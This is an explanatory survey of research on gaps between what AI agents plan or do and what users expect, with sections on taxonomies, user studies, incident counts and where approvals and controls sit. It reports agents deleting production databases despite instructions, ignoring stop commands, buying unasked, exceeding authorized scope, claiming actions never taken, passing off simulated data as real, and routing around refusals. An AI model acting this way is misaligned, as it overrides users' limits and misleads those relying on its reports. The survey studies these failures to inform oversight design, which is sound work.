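# When AI agents do what users did not expect: plan mismatches and the placement of controls, approvals and feedback

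## What is a mismatch between an agent's plan and a user's expectations?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as editing files, clicking through a website or sending messages. Users tend to give it short requests that leave most of the steps open. The agent fills in those steps, which can lead to an expectation mismatch, a difference between what the agent plans or does and what the user assumed it would do. Researchers described versions of this problem for computer interfaces in the 1980s and for aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

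### How a request becomes a series of actions

A user might ask an agent, "Clear up my inbox and tell the client the meeting has moved." Most current agents consist of a language model and a set of tools, which are pieces of software the model can call. Here the tools are functions that search, archive, delete and send mail, and one that reads a calendar. The agent first draws up a plan of the steps it will take, which it may or may not show the user. For this request, the plan might be to fetch the messages, choose which to remove, remove them, look up the meeting in the calendar, find the client's address, and write and send a message.

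The agent then carries out one step and uses the result to choose the next, so the plan changes as it works. If the inbox holds nine thousand messages, the agent may stop judging them one by one and sort them by sender. If meetings with two different clients moved this week, it has to pick one or ask. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, a paper from Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues describe an agent that buys supplies for a business. Its plan may look fine to the user, but the agent has to depart from it when some items are out of stock or the cheapest shop cannot ship until next month. They also imagine a data-gathering agent that cannot get through a website and starts to file a freedom-of-information request instead.

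The user sees only part of what an agent does. An agent may take hundreds of steps, some in parallel or in fractions of a second, which is too fast for anyone to follow. Designers also hide detail on purpose. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) interviewed early adopters who build systems of several cooperating agents. It found that transparency for non-technical users meant making complex behavior simpler and easier to interpret, whereas developers wanted to see the system's internal workings in detail.

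How much a mismatch matters depends on what the agent does out of the user's view. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve failure modes. One mode, limited visibility, covers 38 incidents in which users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or would do next. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to clean up a desktop but could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The counts include only incidents that reached public databases, so they are a poor measure of how often such failures happen.

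### Four kinds of mismatch

The inbox request leaves at least four things open, and each can go wrong separately.

A mismatch over the goal can arise when the user and the agent understand "clear up" differently. One user may want an empty inbox, while another uses the inbox as a to-do list and wants unanswered messages to stand out. An agent that empties the second user's inbox destroys that list. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans a business trip as a holiday. It chooses scenic flights, guided tours and a resort far from the meeting venue, all of which might suit a different traveller.

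The agent's method can also differ from what the user expected, even when the goal is the same. Archiving and deleting messages leave the inbox looking identical, so the user may notice the difference only months later when searching for a message. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent assigned to archive or delete old data on a server deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including project documents the user had meant to review first.

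The authorized scope is the set of actions and resources the user meant to allow for the task. It can be narrower than what the software permits, so technical permissions are a poor guide to it. Connecting a mail account, for example, may give an agent access to every folder and contact when the user had only the inbox and one client in mind. Wang and colleagues call going beyond this scope a boundary violation, and it is the most common of their twelve failure modes, with 261 incidents. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. At a company called PocketOS, a coding agent found an access token that someone had created for managing internet domains. The token also allowed the deletion of production data, and the agent used it to delete the company's production database and backups in about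 nine seconds.

In an execution mismatch, the agent does something other than the step it listed. For example, it plans to "archive newsletters older than a month", which is what the user wants, but it uses the wrong filter and archives everything older than a month. The same mismatch occurs when an agent lists one date and then selects another.

These kinds overlap. If an agent deletes a message from a folder of contracts, both the method and the scope are wrong. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the user would have needed to say or see to prevent the action. "I wanted the unanswered ones kept" corrects the goal, "archive, don't delete" corrects the method, and "only the inbox" corrects the scope. No further instruction would have prevented the wrong filter, because the plan already matched what the user wanted.

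### Errors, missing abilities and unwanted successes

A plain error is a result that fails by a standard nobody disputes. If the meeting has moved to Thursday and the agent writes Tuesday, the message is wrong whatever the user expected. Most mismatches over execution are errors too. A lack of ability is a separate problem. For example, an agent without access to the calendar cannot find out the new time.

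Mismatches over goal, method and scope can occur without any error. For example, an agent might send a client a polite and accurate message that the user wanted to read first. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) use the term "delegation regret" for a user's dissatisfaction with an action that the agent performed well but the user would not have authorized.

An agent can also do exactly what the user expected and still fail. *BASIS* (2026), a study of how agents handle instructions that rest on mistaken beliefs, uses the example of a user who asks for a software package to be reinstalled. The package is already installed, but in a different Python environment from the one in use. An agent that follows the instruction literally repeats the installation, and the original problem remains. In the inbox task, a user might give the client's old address and the agent might use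 it. In such cases, the agent's action matches the user's expectation, but the user has a mistaken belief that needs correcting.

A missing ability can cause a mismatch when the agent works around it without making that clear. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot a well-known dataset of leaf measurements. The tool that ran its code had no internet access, although ChatGPT could browse the web by other means, so it made the chart from simulated data. A refusal would have been an easily understood limitation, but the chart looked like what they had asked for.

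### Older explanations of the gap

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two distances between a person and a computer, often called Norman's gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between the user's goals and the commands that the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the user needs to know to judge whether the goal has been reached. In the paper's example of the gulf of evaluation, a user wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank but has only a gauge of the current level. The gauge gives the information in the wrong form, so the user must watch it and work out the rate in their head.

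An agent does most of the work of translating a goal into commands, so one sentence can replace several hundred clicks. But it widens the gulf of evaluation. Someone who drags messages into an archive by hand sees each one go and can drag it back, whereas someone who delegates the job may see only a line of text reporting that the inbox is clear. Hutchins and colleagues saw this weakness in any conversational interface, which they called an "intermediary to a hidden world". The gulf of execution also remains. Formal planning languages required people to state a goal as a set of exact conditions, which was laborious but precise. Ordinary language is easier to use but, as Bansal and colleagues note, ambiguous.

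Research on cockpits explains why users notice a mismatch late. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots worked with the flight management system, including an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, later described the general pattern of automation surprises, in which the autopilot does something the crew did not expect, or does not do something they did expect. A surprise starts with a misunderstanding, for example when the system changes mode by itself, based on the pilots' inputs, its internal logic and its sensor readings. The crew then misjudges what the automation will do. The displays usually contain the information that would correct the mistake, but crews generally detect the problem from the aircraft's behaviour,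 when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little room to recover.

Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. All three conditions can hold for the inbox agent. The comparison is limited because pilots train for years on automation with a fixed set of functions, and Woods and Sarter credit that expertise with keeping most breakdowns harmless. An ordinary user has no such training, and the agent can take a far wider range of actions. Woods and Sarter also found that designers often responded to evidence of a surprise by pointing out that the system had "performed as designed", which may be true but does not help the crew.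 This finding applies well to agents.

Studies of conversation describe how people avoid such gaps with each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and rely on when they act together. Two pianists playing a duet must agree on the piece (coordination of content) and match each other's entrances, volume and tempo (coordination of process). Building common ground takes work. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant and keep writing, or phone, until each believes the other has understood well enough for their purpose.

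The qualification "for the purpose at hand" matters for agents because some tasks need more shared understanding than others. Archiving a newsletter needs very little, since a wrong guess wastes only a moment of the user's time. Sending a message to a client needs more. Even the phrase "the client" depends on common ground. A colleague in the same office would know who it meant, but an agent must find out from the calendar, from earlier exchanges or by asking.

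### What user and agent have to tell each other

Much of the older work on software agents dealt with how to make their activity visible. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) considered that work alongside agents that operate a computer for their users, and found that the older work had hardly addressed one category of design questions, the user's mental model and expectations. Bansal and colleagues start from common ground, in the sense of a working agreement about the task, and list twelve challenges in establishing it.

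Three of them concern what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, the preferences it should respect along the way, and what it should do differently next time. In the inbox example, the user might ask for a list of open questions to answer, tell the agent not to delete anything, and afterwards say that invoices should stay where they are.

Five concern what the user needs to learn from the agent. The user needs to know what the agent can do, including whether it can make permanent changes and whether a user can interrupt it without side effects. The user also needs to know what the agent is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it has achieved the goal. A mail agent that reports only "done" claims to have achieved the goal but gives no evidence and leaves out the other four.

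The remaining four apply in both directions: how the user can verify the agent's behaviour, how the agent can avoid seeming inconsistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account. Choosing the level of detail is especially difficult. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every draft and schedule change. Among dozens of updates, the user overlooks the important one, that the agent has moved a post to the day of a sensitive industry event. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents ask permission for costly or irreversible actions, spell out steps likely to surprise the user and say less about those the user already expects. This is sensible, but the agent has to estimate what the user expects, which is uncertain. Their list is based on their experience of building agents and on earlier literature, so it shows where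 information can go missing but not how often it does.

### Where a control can sit

A task offers six points at which a user can find out about a mismatch or limit its effects.

| Point in the task | Control | In the inbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | A clarifying question, which the agent asks because the request has more than one reading, or a limit that the user sets in advance | "Which client do you mean?"; no access outside the inbox |
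| On the plan | A plan review: the user sees the plan before execution and accepts, edits or rejects it | The user changes "delete" to "archive" |
| Before an action | An approval prompt: a request for permission to take one specific action | The user sees the message and its recipients before it goes out |
| Between actions | A checkpoint: a pause at which the user checks work already done before the agent continues | The user looks through the first fifty archived messages |
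| During execution | Interruption, with the help of a trace, the record of the agent's actions | The user sees contracts disappearing and stops the agent |
| Afterwards | Undo, and feedback for the next task | The user restores the contracts and tells the agent to leave them alone |

The kind of mismatch affects when a check is useful. A wrong goal is easiest to correct before the plan exists, because every later step depends on it. A plan review can expose a wrong method if the plan is specific enough to distinguish, for example, archiving from deleting. For scope, an approval prompt that lists the recipients reveals much more than a plan step such as "notify the client". A plan review cannot catch a mismatch in execution, because the plan was right and the fault is visible only in the action itself or its trace.

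Wang and colleagues group the user's powers more broadly, into bounding what an agent will do, stopping it while it acts and reversing what it has done, and their incidents include failures of all three. In one, a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues infer that a prohibition in a prompt is just another request for the agent to weigh, whereas a real boundary would make the action impossible. In another incident, a director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw delete her Gmail messages in bulk. Repeated stop commands from her phone had no effect, and the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. Whether a user can reverse an action depends on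 what it left intact. An archived message can be restored, but a message about a meeting can't be taken back once the client has read it.

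## What do users assume an agent will do, and where do agents depart from it?

A user who asks an agent to book a holiday home is unlikely to add that it should choose the right dates or stop before paying. People tend to notice such assumptions only when something violates them. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) deliberately violated some of these assumptions and recorded how people reacted. They studied agents that operate ordinary software by clicking, typing and scrolling.

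### A researcher in the role of the agent

The team first drew up a taxonomy of the choices that designers of such agents face. They based a draft on nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, which they tried out or watched in demonstrations, and then asked eight practitioners in design and AI what it lacked. The final version has 21 subcategories in four groups: the user's query, the explanation of the agent's activity, the user's control over it, and the user's mental model, meaning the user's beliefs about how the agent works and what it will do. The team added the mental model group after the interviews.

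The researchers then tested the taxonomy with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person produces the responses of what looks like a working system. A researcher in another room played the agent over a video call. Participants typed requests into a chat window, watched the cursor move around a real website and could press a button to interrupt. They learned only at the end that a person had been moving the cursor. This method let the researchers introduce a chosen error at a chosen moment instead of waiting for a real agent to make one.

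All 20 participants worked for the same technology company as most of the research team. Fourteen were engineers, three were designers and three were product managers, and all had at least read about agents or seen a demonstration. Half used the holiday rental site Airbnb and half used Apple's online shop. The tasks covered six conditions.

| Condition | Holiday rental | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
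| Ambiguous request | Find results for a trip to Springfield, a name that several towns share | Learn about Apple TV, a name that several products share |
| Correct result | Find a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog | Find a yellow iPad with the smallest storage |
| Agent gets stuck | Show only waterfront homes under $500 a night; the agent cannot find the waterfront option and goes round in a loop | Compare it with a yellow iPad mini; the agent cannot find yellow and goes round in a loop |
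| Wrong result without warning | Choose a home for 1 to 5 September; the agent selects other dates | Choose an iPad mini with a warranty; the agent selects the wrong warranty option |
| Purchase | Pay for the reservation | None listed |
| Message to another person | None listed | Ask for advice about the warranty; the agent opens a customer service chat |

The paper says that each participant did six tasks, but it lists only five for each website. The purchase appears only in the rental site's list, and the chat only in the shop's. If the lists are correct, no participant faced both the purchase and the chat, so the study cannot show whether the same person treats money and social contact differently.

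### How expectations changed with the task

Participants with a specific goal tended to picture the steps in advance. One wanted to automate a routine on a website and expected the agent to follow an exact order, say precisely what it was doing and come back at the end. Participants with an exploratory goal, such as planning a trip to an unfamiliar country, wanted suggestions and some discussion along the way. They were also more forgiving of errors, because a vague request seemed more likely to go wrong. An agent that offers alternatives would please users with an exploratory goal and annoy those with a specific one, and the wording of a request may not show which kind of goal the user has.

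Participants disagreed about whether the agent should make assumptions when a request was ambiguous. One compared it to a personal assistant, who would know which city the boss was in without asking. Others thought it could take missing dates from a calendar or learn from how it had handled similar requests, although they wanted a say in what personal information it used. Another participant objected to any guess when choosing a product, because if the agent opened the page for one product, they might never find out that the one they wanted existed. Several wanted it to stop and list the options.

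Some of this disagreement came from differences between the tasks. One participant objected when the agent chose between two completely different products, but did not mind it guessing in another task where the options had similar results. Any rule for when an agent should ask would have to consider how much a wrong guess would matter.

Familiarity with the website mattered separately from risk. People were comfortable handing over tasks on websites they knew well. One person did not consider registering a bus card high stakes, but still wanted the agent to go step by step because they had never done it themselves.

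Participants consistently wanted to give permission before the agent did anything irreversible. Their tolerance also depended on how much money was involved. One thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza, once it had worked correctly a few times, but would hesitate over larger purchases. Another wanted the agent to log in and add a payment method without interrupting them, then stop just before the final click. This is demanding because the agent has to recognize which click is final. Participants also worried about the agent contacting other people, and one found it "a bit scary" when it moved to contact customer service.

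Participants also made assumptions about what an agent would leave alone. One expected a browser agent to stay in the browser and to ask before turning on a microphone. Another never wanted an agent to open a health app. Participants who had seen and accepted a plan expected to hear about any change to it, at the time or in a summary at the end.

Participants wanted the agent's actions to always be visible, but generally agreed they would not watch closely in everyday use, because watching would use up the time they had hoped to save. Several pointed out that errors could then go unnoticed, and one said an interrupt button was "definitely not enough" for a user who was looking elsewhere. Outside a laboratory, errors like the planted wrong dates would cause harm in this way. Cheng and colleagues describe what participants said about such errors but do not report how many people caught them.

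The first author sorted 612 quotations from the sessions and found that every one fitted an existing subcategory of the taxonomy. The researchers had used the taxonomy to design the tasks, which weakens this result as support for it. The participants' reasons for wanting different things are more useful.

### First-time users of Operator and Manus

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed people using real agents. They reviewed how companies advertised 102 products marketed as agents and chose one task for each of the three main uses they found. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and work out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Each of the 31 participants attempted two tasks with Operator or with Manus, a general-purpose agent that works with its own browser and files. Most used chatbots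 often, but none had used an agent before.

The participants thought aloud as they worked, describing what they noticed, wanted and wondered about. The interviewer occasionally asked what they believed was happening and what they expected next. The researchers grouped the problems under five barriers: agents behaved in ways that did not fit users' mental models, assumed users trusted them with sensitive matters, did not adapt to different ways of working together, gave users too much to read and explain, and judged their own progress and limits badly.

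Some participants misunderstood which part of the job was theirs. Operator asked people to sign in to Google Slides using "Take Over", a control that lets the user briefly operate its browser. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one said. Other participants typed only the first step of a task, meaning to supply the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. One person expected too little of the agent, thinking they had to provide source material for the slides, and was surprised when it did the research itself.

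Agents also acted on wrong assumptions about the user. A participant who asked for a talk about bats received slides of bat pictures with very little text, which only an expert could have presented. Another complained that the agent planning their trip never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. A third explained that "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". For the same reason, researchers who only ask people to list their requirements in advance are likely to miss some.

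Fourteen participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website's bot defences blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without showing an error message. Some participants did not realize it had failed, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own ignorance. One wondered whether hiding the progress log would make the agent faster.

Even so, participants completed most of the tasks and liked the agents. Average scores for each combination of agent and task ranged from 69.8 to 90.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The researchers had picked tasks they knew to be doable, and novelty may have raised the scores. Still, a person can give an agent a high score while misunderstanding what it is doing. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of language models in general, gives another reason to distrust ratings. The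 study presented the same model to users as either state-of-the-art or entry-level. Users had a better impression of the model when it was described as more advanced, and the gap did not close as they used it.

### What users report from everyday use

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied failures that happened outside research settings in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They screened 1,850 Reddit posts, kept the 221 that described unexpected bad outcomes with agents that operate graphical interfaces, and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. They grouped the failures by the stage at which they occurred: understanding and planning, carrying out actions, producing a result, or dealing with errors and corrections.

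At the first stage, an agent that was supposed to create a spreadsheet made a survey instead. Another read the drinks brand name Yidiandian literally, as "a little bit" in Chinese. While carrying out actions, one agent responded to a weather question by starting to operate the user's computer, and the user wondered whether it was about to change the language. Another clicked the control that stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage. A third bought two of an item without telling the user.

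At the result stage, an agent looking for flights selected the 18th and 27th when the user had asked for the 19th and 26th. Cheng and colleagues introduced this kind of error deliberately, but here it occurred on its own. At the last stage, some agents got stuck in loops, and users found instructions hard to refine. An agent might order too much if the user gave no quantity, or type "example" into the address field if the user gave no address.

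These stages describe where in its work the agent failed, so they don't correspond one-to-one to the kinds of mismatch users experience. The survey was the wrong goal, operating the computer to answer a weather question probably exceeded the authorized scope, and the wrong dates were an execution error. The evidence is also uneven because Zhang and colleagues quote fears alongside events. For example, some users worried that an agent might delete their files but did not report that one had.

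A much larger collection of posts gives some idea of which complaints are common. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. They left out cases where the agent could not do the task. They found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts and sorted the instances into 23 categories.

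In the largest category, with 15.4% of instances, the agent kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of instances, departed from an agreed or expected course in 11.5%, reported actions they had never taken in 10.3%, and acted outside the task in 7.5%. Users complained more often about agents that took a consequential step without asking (4.2%) than about agents that asked needlessly (1.2%). One user compared GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, with a human developer, who "would pause and ask". That user had apparently carried over an expectation from working with colleagues without ever writing it into a prompt.

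These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. People post about experiences that stand out, several of the communities were about coding, and the search missed about a third of the instances when checked against human judgments.

### What each method can reveal

Staging errors lets researchers show every participant the same mismatch at the same point and compare their reactions. Researchers can also stage a risky action without waiting for a real agent to take one. But they can only stage problems they have thought of, and a person playing an agent does not reproduce a real agent's delays or stranger mistakes.

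Thinking aloud is better than a later interview at exposing misunderstandings that users do not know they have. The participant who blamed their own ignorance when the agent froze could not have reported the failure in an interview, because they did not realize there had been one. But people who are describing an agent's every move watch it far more closely than they would at home, so these sessions probably underestimate how much users miss.

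Interviews and online posts cover real losses, such as the screen recording, which a 20-minute session is unlikely to produce, but they depend on people noticing and remembering problems. Mittal and colleagues tested memory with 73 experienced agent users. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had not met their expectations on a delegated task. Only 36 described a specific case that counted, and together these cases covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Every category was familiar to at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery and apology said they had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

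How often people recalled a category was almost unrelated to how many recognized it in a scenario (a correlation of −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The ranking of complaints on Reddit was also nearly unrelated to recognition (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, and a vivid scenario may prompt some people to claim an experience they did not quite have. Still, the gap between recall and recognition is large enough to cast doubt on any ranking of mismatches based on open questions alone. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, which would make unprompted accounts least reliable for those failures.

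A prediction test would record a user's assumption before the outcome can influence it. The researcher pauses the agent, asks the participant what it will do next, and then reveals the action. Researchers already use a version of this test with simpler systems. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants predicted whether an AI classifier would label each of eight examples as forged or authentic, rated their confidence and gave their reasons. The ratings and reasons are useful because, as *Micro-entries* (2020) points out, a person can predict correctly without knowing why the system behaves that way. *Micro-entries* also suggests asking for predictions throughout a session, which would suit an agent that takes many steps.

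None of the agent studies above scored predictions in this way. Shome and colleagues came closest, since their interviewer asked participants what they expected next, but they did not systematically compare the answers with what the agent did. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists prediction tests among the established ways to study people's beliefs about AI. One study it cites for such structured tests, from 2020, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A scored test with a current agent could be quite simple. For example, participants could predict, just before the payment page, whether the agent will pay, ask or stop.

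Such a test would measure only one meaning of "expect", what users predict an agent will do. A user may correctly predict that an agent will pay without asking and still object when it does. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) covers the other meaning, what an agent should do. Its participants judge how appropriate each possible action would be when a language model divides money on someone's behalf. This second meaning matters more for authorized scope, and a prediction test would need separate questions to measure it.

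No single method is enough, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) recommends using more than one because their results can disagree. It cites a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. Cheng and colleagues planted errors, asked participants to think aloud, and questioned them after each task. Asking participants to predict what would happen next just before each error would have shown whether the error surprised them.

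### Findings about people and findings about models

The three main studies had 20, 31 and 14 participants, enough to discover kinds of mismatch but not to estimate how common they are. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that participants from their own company may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. Much of the evidence comes mainly from technical people. Of the 14 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed, 12 were men, and many worked or studied in technology. In the survey of 73 people by Mittal and colleagues, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Shome and colleagues recruited more widely, but their participants all came from a US setting and were relatively young. Older people or people who rarely use AI may assume quite different things.

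Operator, Manus and the other products in the 2025 accounts have since given way to more capable models. Those agents missed small buttons, were one column off when selecting in a spreadsheet and got dates wrong by a day, but how often they did so in 2025 is weak evidence about current agents. Mittal and colleagues found some sign of change in the posts they studied. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.4% of reported instances in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026, while the share of complaints about agents that ran on, stopped early or wasted resources grew. They suggest that users now hand over larger tasks. However, the shares must add up to 100%, so a fall in one group pushes up the others even if nothing else changes.

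Cheng and colleagues' findings on goals, familiarity and consequences depend less on the state of the technology, because a person produced every action. The same applies to the findings that participants in the other studies left out a preference or misread their own role. A better model might infer the number of beds from past bookings, but it could not infer a preference the user has never expressed anywhere. These expectations can change with experience, however. The participant who would let an agent pay for pizza after a few successes described this kind of growing trust, so people who use more reliable agents may check less and delegate more.

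Better models will not necessarily correct users' beliefs about what an agent can access. Pochampally and colleagues, who studied students delegating everyday tasks, note that users inevitably have an incomplete picture of an agent that works across files, emails and scheduling tools. Sanchez and colleagues give an example from programming. Developers list files in a file called .gitignore to keep them out of a project's recorded history, and a user might believe that this also stops a coding agent from reading them. If it doesn't, the user may unknowingly send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company, even when the agent does the task well.

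## Which actions do users want to approve in advance?

If an agent asked permission for every step of the inbox task, the user would have to answer thousands of prompts. Most people want to approve some actions in advance but not others. Five properties of an action seem to matter: whether the user can undo it, whether other people will see it, what it costs, what private information it exposes, and whether the user asked for it. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' sessions, for instance, consistently wanted to approve irreversible actions in advance. These properties often occur together, so it is harder to tell how much each one matters. A message to a client, for example, is hard to take back, another person reads it, and it may reveal something private.

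### Five tasks and one unexpected email

Pochampally and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, compared how the same users reacted to several tasks. They chose 20 computer science undergraduates from 64 students who answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, edit files and send messages. Each session took about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account.

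The students asked OpenClaw to find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| Rating | Find deadline | Send email | Compare offers | Plan schedule | Check submission |
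|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Supervision required | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| Transparency (knowing what the agent would do before it acted) | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Demand for approval | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| Need to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

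The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it to the student first. Trust was lower for this task, at 3.10, and demand for approval was higher, at 4.65, while no other task scored above 2.85 for approval. The difference from every other task was statistically significant for approval, as was the difference in trust from every task except the schedule. Ratings for supervision, transparency and the need to check the result did not differ reliably between tasks. The students seem to have wanted control just before the email went out more than they wanted to watch the agent closely throughout.

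Their written comments support this. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. At the end of the session, 15 asked for better previews before actions and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts.

### Delegation regret

A user who feels delegation regret understands the action and objects only that the agent did not ask permission. Pochampally and colleagues distinguish this from trust violations, in which the system produces a wrong or harmful result, and from automation surprises like those in cockpits, which leave the user confused. To avoid delegation regret, the user needs a chance to intervene before the action, because neither better output nor a better explanation afterwards would solve the problem.

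One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still expected it to stop for a review, because they might have wanted to "include or exclude some particular context". The student had not approved the exact wording. A prompt with only the question "Send email to your professor?" would have been of little use, because the student needed to see the text and be able to change it.

The concept fits other parts of the data less well. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file to their folder, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned this. Their reaction is closer to an automation surprise. A new file is easy to delete, so a line in the trace would probably have been enough.

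The email also scored lowest for success and usefulness, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker result. A weaker result is less likely to explain why students wanted to approve the email, since the schedule had the second-lowest success score and students had little wish to approve it. None of the seven ratings measured regret directly. The researchers inferred it from students who praised the result but were uncomfortable that the agent had acted without asking.

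### Do irreversibility and visibility matter more than stakes?

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students appeared to withdraw trust because an action was both irreversible and visible to other people, rather than because of its stakes alone. They rely mainly on comparing the email, which they classed as moderate stakes, with the submission check, which they classed as high stakes because an error could lead a student to hand in the wrong file for a grade. The submission check scored 3.80 for trust and 2.40 for approval, much like the low-stakes tasks.

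The comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent only gave advice about the submission. The student could check the file and then submit it, so it was the student who took the high-stakes action. The study therefore provides little evidence of how students would react if an agent took such an action itself.

The paper labels both the email and the submission check as irreversible, with moderate privacy. If both labels are right, irreversibility cannot explain why students reacted so differently to the two tasks. That explanation works only if the submission check counts as reversible, on the grounds that a student can ignore advice.

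The email task was also the only one in which the agent sent anything to another person. The email was irreversible and went to a professor in the student's name, without a preview. Any of these factors could have caused the reaction. The students also all did the tasks in the same order, so the advice in later tasks may have seemed harmless after an unexpected email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the cause, and they propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately. It might compare archiving a message, permanently deleting a private note, changing an entry in a shared calendar, and sending an email, all with similar stakes. Repeating it with higher stakes would show whether stakes matter too.

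Another experiment suggests that users sometimes welcome an action even when other people will notice it and it cannot be undone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Seventy-eight participants were in groups that received an approval prompt for all seven. Of these, 67 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, although a call cannot be undone. Only 20 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Both actions reach other people, but the call is a routine enquiry, while the post makes the user's movements public.

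Between 36% and 44% approved each of the other five actions: buying travel insurance for $12, buying an airport lounge pass for $25, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. The two prices are too close together to show how cost affects the decision. People who approved an action, such as the airport call, may also still have been glad to be asked first.

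### What an agent may do and what the user asked for

Private information mattered little in the Virginia Tech ratings, perhaps because the documents were invented. It matters much more to people who use agents at work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 98.1% said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other permissions. Yet 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing a file, but if the file contains a password, the user cannot undo the disclosure.

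By this standard, most respondents would refuse the inbox agent before it began. But they may have been thinking of coding agents, which seldom need someone's email. Fewer respondents ruled out deletion altogether (23.4%), although 69.2% were less likely to allow it than other actions. Some interviewees relied on backups or on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, so they could sometimes recover what an agent deleted. Most respondents were also more willing to grant access in a controlled or isolated environment (82.2%) or where it had clear bounds (81.3%).

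About two-thirds of respondents (67.3%) were also less likely to grant a request for an action that did not fit the task. Salerno and colleagues found that agents could exceed the authorized scope while staying within their technical permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's README, the introductory document for people who use the code. Neither agent necessarily broke a permission rule, and a system that checked only whether they stayed inside the permitted folders would not have caught these changes.

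The same problem can arise when a user says no. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. He could not tell whether this route respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if a user refuses to let the inbox agent permanently delete some contracts, the agent might instead move them to a bin that empties automatically after 30 days. It would have obeyed the refusal literally, but the contracts would still end up permanently deleted.

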